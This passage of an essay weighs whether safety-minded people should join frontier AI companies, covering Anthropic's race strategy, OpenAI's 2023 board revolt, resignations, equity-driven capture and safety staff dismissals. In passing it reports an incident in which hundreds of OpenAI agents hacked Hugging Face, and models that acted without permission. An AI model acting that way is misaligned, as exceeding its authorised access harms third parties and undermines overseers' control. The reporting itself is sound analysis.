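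Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the first and third reasons could make safety work less valuable but could hardly make it harmful. He thought the fourth could make it harmful if safety teams did more to make a company look safe than to make it safe, because the public would then let the company keep building more powerful models. Remmelt agreed that this was the central argument, and added that no one can make such general-purpose systems safe while companies enlarge them so quickly. Cotton-Barratt was more hopeful, because he thought methods of controlling AI might only need to work long enough for people to get important safety research out of it. He also doubted that regulators and investors could tell a strong safety team from a weak one, in which case one more good researcher would do little to improve the company's image. Remmelt conceded that this was "a fair argument".

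Cotton-Barratt's last point is a strong reply to the claim that an individual researcher does harm by making the company look safer. It is a weaker reply to the spillover objection, since a better researcher may well produce techniques that improve the product. How serious this is depends on the project. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, has a less obvious commercial benefit than making models follow instructions.

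Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 career review for 80,000 Hours, told Remmelt that his organisation disagreed, and that even non-safety roles at these companies could be the best step for some readers. After the exchange, 80,000 Hours removed a prompt engineering job at Anthropic from its job board. Six months later, it made its advice on non-safety roles much stricter.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt frontier AI development, makes no exception for safety staff. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she tells people who joined a frontier company because they trusted it, or hoped to influence it, to "wake up and quit". She admits that the alternative is less glamorous and less clear than following a rich, well-organised corporation's instructions, but thinks it at least leads in the right direction. Her main concern,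 as the title suggests, is that the job corrupts employees' judgement, so she has less to say to someone who expects to keep an independent mind and is asking only whether a particular safety project speeds up AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Its president, Nate Soares, is less categorical than Elmore about working on AI. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you expect to build it more safely than your competitors would, and says he has no confident answer. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Soares is criticising the leaders of AI companies, but an employee who joins because a careful company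 is better than a careless one relies on the same excuse.

Evan Hubinger left MIRI to work at Anthropic in January 2023, but remained a MIRI research associate. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* he conceded that Anthropic's capabilities work "absolutely has negative externalities", including more competition between companies. He thought that building advanced models to study their safety and influence other developers could still be a sensible gamble, especially for someone as pessimistic about AI as he was. He suggested that one way to limit the damage was not to publish advances in capabilities.

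### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

A strong new company puts competitive pressure on its rivals even if it keeps its discoveries secret. In a passage quoted by Remmelt, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that anyone could trust Anthropic's leaders enough to justify its plan. Without that trust, he wrote, supporting Anthropic meant only "adding another player to an AI arms race". Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". What Anthropic promised about accelerating the field matters to people who joined believing it would follow the frontier without advancing it.

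Anthropic publicly expressed reluctance to speed up AI progress but did not promise to avoid it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said that it generally did not publish capabilities research for this reason, but words such as "generally" left it room to change course.

Carlsmith says there is at least some evidence that certain early investors understood Anthropic to have made a firmer commitment, which would conflict with the company's later policy and behaviour. But according to Remmelt, Anthropic also told potential investors that it would build a model ten times more capable, which gave them reason to expect the opposite. Investors' recollections are therefore weak evidence of a binding promise, though they do show that Anthropic benefited from a reputation for restraint.

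Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI companies, and Amodei wrote that it had sometimes given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

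Carlsmith distinguishes between breaking a promise and giving up a sincere reluctance. He thinks Anthropic gave up enough through its early restraint to show that the reluctance was real. If the company had broken a promise, he would think that was bad and would trust its other safety commitments less. He wrote this shortly before joining Anthropic and did not claim to have investigated the matter in detail.

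The distinction is fair when judging Anthropic's honesty, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to work there. Even if Anthropic was sincerely reluctant, giving in to competition speeds up the race just as much. A person making that decision should not count on Anthropic to stay behind the frontier, whatever it once intended.

### Zarkesh's letter and the training delay

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did reinforcement learning research and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written about three months after resigning, Zarkesh (2026) described how Anthropic's attitude to capabilities research had changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do it at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps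 to build better AI, as desirable.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic has helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's, a technique called distillation. In the letter, Zarkesh does not estimate the size of these effects or accuse the company's leaders of bad faith, and credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, important safety precedents and real sacrifices.

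Zarkesh's more original argument is about the justification for staying ahead. Carlsmith thinks the only viable reasons for trying to build superintelligence depend on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. This applies the replaceability argument to whole companies, and it is most persuasive when the other companies are reckless. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic therefore has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, which makes cooperation harder. As a counterexample, Zarkesh cites OpenAI's publication of figures on how well its models predict text, which companies normally guard closely. Developers could use such figures to agree on a pace of progress. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", but allows that OpenAI may expect such an agreement to suit its own interests.

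Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", not simply an attempt to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. It relies on the same pressure on competitors that Karnofsky described. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would give even a new recruit some influence over rivals, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in the strategy's success.

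Staying ahead could also help if Anthropic used its lead to stop and work on safety. In the critical analysis *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author CA23 (2026) believes this is the company's real plan but expects the lead to be less than a month. If so, capabilities staff are speeding up AI development in exchange for very little extra time.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he said that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its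 weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Zarkesh, who updated the letter the next day, Anthropic was also moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, the reverse of the transfers that Remmelt had feared.

The delay may set Anthropic back by much more time than it gains for the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimates it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group, which wants all AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, was more impressed by Anthropic's experiment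 of waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. If the company kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group's model predicts that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

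## What employment does to influence and judgement

Many safety-concerned people hope to steer the company that employs them, and for that reason they accept that their work may speed up AI. Their ability to steer it depends on how much power staff have and on whether they still want the same things after years of working there.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the company and was supposed to put benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits. Two of them later testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner said they had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Tasha McCauley said the board doubted whether it could trust what he said. She also described growing doubts about whether the board still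 had meaningful control over the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Three days after the dismissal, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Employees have great power when nearly all of them agree, but here they used it against directors who were trying to hold the chief executive to account.

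The employees who signed the letter also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. Altman told an audience at Davos that a mass resignation would have destroyed everyone's equity, which for many employees was most of their wealth, and he called their willingness to do it "quite unusual" (Fortune, 2024). But the letter was a threat to resign, and if it worked, the employees would keep both their jobs and the share sale, so signing it was also the best way to protect their money.

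Employees also had reasons other than money to sign. The directors had barely explained their decision, and many employees thought the company would collapse. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", but he signed the letter to try to save the company. Toner later said that people who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to speak up in case he stayed in power, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an independent review had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the employees were not simply choosing money over safety. Their revolt is still a bad sign for anyone who hopes to restrain a company from inside, because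 a safety-concerned minority cannot do so unless its colleagues agree.

### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line quoted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Fortune reported later in May that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Sutskever made no public complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

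Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". OpenAI still dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Later that year it also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on that team, testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards products while she was there. The team's members were offered a chance to find other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left.

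Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign its exit agreement. The following month, Vox revealed that the agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and that those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature on them. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and removed the clause from its exit paperwork.

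Carlsmith notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since stopped using and enforcing. He thinks it was bad that they existed.

A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere, especially if it costs them money. It is weaker evidence about the company, because employees who are content, or who disagree with their leaders but think they can do more good inside, seldom publish their reasons for staying. Public resignations therefore tend to make a company look worse than a survey of its safety staff might. Non-disparagement agreements have the opposite effect, because they hide the complaints of former employees who signed them. Specific claims that others can check, such as whether a team received its computing power, are more useful than the number of people who left.

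### Pay and equity

Capture occurs when an employee's judgement or speech shifts towards the employer's interests. Pay is the most obvious cause. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Much of the pay at these companies comes as shares, which can become extremely valuable. Sutskever estimated in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

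Another commenter asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting equity. The commenter argued that someone whose job includes judging Claude's character should not stand to lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release is unsafe.

An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that the equity hardly affected their decisions. They had pledged half of it to charity, and could not recall thinking about its value when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. They thought social surroundings influenced people far more, and that living in Berkeley instead of San Francisco could easily matter ten times as much as equity. Someone answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt their claim, but remained confident of it.

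The employee also pointed out that giving shares to charity, a common precaution, does not remove the bias, because the donor still wants the charity to receive more. Even an employee with no shares has nearly the same incentive if colleagues plan to give much larger amounts to the causes that employee supports. Anthropic strengthens this incentive by matching donations of equity, three to one for relatively early employees and one to one for later ones, up to a limit. By the same reasoning, anyone whose favourite causes depend on these donations has an interest in Anthropic's success, even if they work somewhere else.

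Commenters disagreed about whether giving up equity would make an employee more persuasive. One thought a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Another thought this could work among colleagues, who all lose money together, but not with the public, which often assumes that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest. He added that equity can do harm even without distorting anyone's beliefs, since what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. But he did not want to turn the money down casually, because he could donate it, support his family or pay for his own projects later. He decided to accept it for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. In the meantime, he would try to live in a way that left him comfortable with quitting and with the shares losing their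 value.

This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on Carlsmith noticing when he should leave. A company could deal with the problem more directly by paying safety staff in cash instead of equity. He considered this, but pointed out that if the cash were worth less, researchers who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capabilities work. Cash of equal value would avoid that, though an employee could still fear losing a large salary.

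### Colleagues

Carlsmith was also concerned that a company could become an echo chamber. He had published many of his main views about AI before joining, so he and others could see how they changed, and he planned to keep in touch with people who thought differently. He did not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. A record of his earlier views can show that he changed his mind, but not whether he did so because of capture or because he learned something true.

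One commenter thought that people should have an explicit plan for resisting the opinions of those they spend most time with. The commenter said this applies to AI pessimists too, but that it is fair to expect more of people whose company may destroy the world. Someone who leaves Anthropic to campaign for a pause also gains colleagues who agree with one another.

### Speech and apparent endorsement

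Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent considerable time agreeing on what he could publish. He needs the company's approval for writing about his work there, such as the document that describes Claude's intended character. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he is not speaking for the company. He also informally tells its communications staff what he plans to write about AI.

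These terms are generous, but the company still controls what he publishes on the subject he knows best from the inside. Carlsmith expected other pressures, including confidential information, lack of time, colleagues' informal disapproval and closer public scrutiny of his writing. He said that being unable to write publicly as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A less well-known applicant may find such terms harder to get, but can still ask for them before signing a contract.

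Employees can also lend a company credibility without saying anything, as Remmelt warned. Carlsmith tried to limit this by listing his disagreements with the company. He also said he would not feel obliged to defend it, or to object every time it did something he disliked. His statement helps people who read it, but many more will know only that he works there.

Another commenter said that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views on the danger, but those views did not appear to guide the company's lobbying. The commenter suggested that staff ask the policy team about its work and press it to express those views to politicians. Employees who do this offset some of the trust that their presence creates.

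### Coxon, Hubinger and Benton

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining research, which is capabilities work, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He also thought agreements between American companies to slow down had become more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

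Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He could say that he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on.

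Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not resign. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that concern among employees generally increases with seniority.

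These statements are evidence against a simple kind of capture, in which employees gradually stop believing in the danger. They do not rule out another kind, in which employees remain frightened but come to accept their employer's view that the race is inevitable and that a careful company should win it. Coxon told TIME about such an attitude, describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. Hubinger may have stayed for this reason or because he has correctly judged where he is most useful, and it is impossible to tell which from his public statements.

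Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team and published his reasons about two weeks later, on 11 September. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He wants the companies to restrain themselves together, but doubts that politicians will support this while nobody outside the companies can see how fast the technology is advancing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. He did not claim that the safety research he left was useless.

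### Bengio's appeal

A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claims that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that one American company must get there before the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

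Bengio said he was not judging those who stay, and conceded that there are "real reasons to continue". The main one was that insiders have far more information and resources to bring about change than the public does. He also said he had played down warnings for years because he loved his research and could not face the thought that it might do harm. He spent most of his career at a university, so his account suggests that attachment to the work can distort judgement even without a frontier company's pay.

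Yoshua Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he is recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work when he told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you". His interest does not make his argument wrong, but the argument has a gap. Even if safety teams cannot stop the race, their members might still do more good where they are than at LawZero.

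### The dismissals at OpenAI

On the day Bengio's appeal appeared, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the company's safety committees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which hundreds of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident independently, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

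The third, Jasmine Wang, said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) says that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press and said they had tried to follow rules that were still changing.

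OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the company denied firing the researchers for warning about AI. Without the company's evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, Korbak and colleagues argue, staff who do not know which contacts with outside evaluators could get them fired will probably avoid some useful ones. They asked OpenAI to set out clear rules.

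### What changed afterwards

The clearest success came in 2024, when former employees and journalists exposed OpenAI's exit agreements and the company abandoned them. That made it easier for others to speak, and OpenAI gave up little by doing it. The resignations did not save the Superalignment team or get it the computing power OpenAI had promised.

Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that President Trump largely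 dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI that month, but he had already been working on legislation, and Congress has not passed the bill.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the reaction to timing. Most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in 2026, so the public was more receptive to a warning about AI than it had been to Leike's. Hubinger and Marks probably also helped, because their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. Both had influence in this case because they were still at the company.

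Employees who spoke up while still at the companies had some effect before Coxon left. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated the incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

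On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. The timing suggests that public pressure helped, although the Hugging Face incident had already given him a strong reason to promise it. Within three weeks, OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact. Anthropic gave up more when it delayed training in November, but Amodei did not attribute the delay to anyone's resignation.
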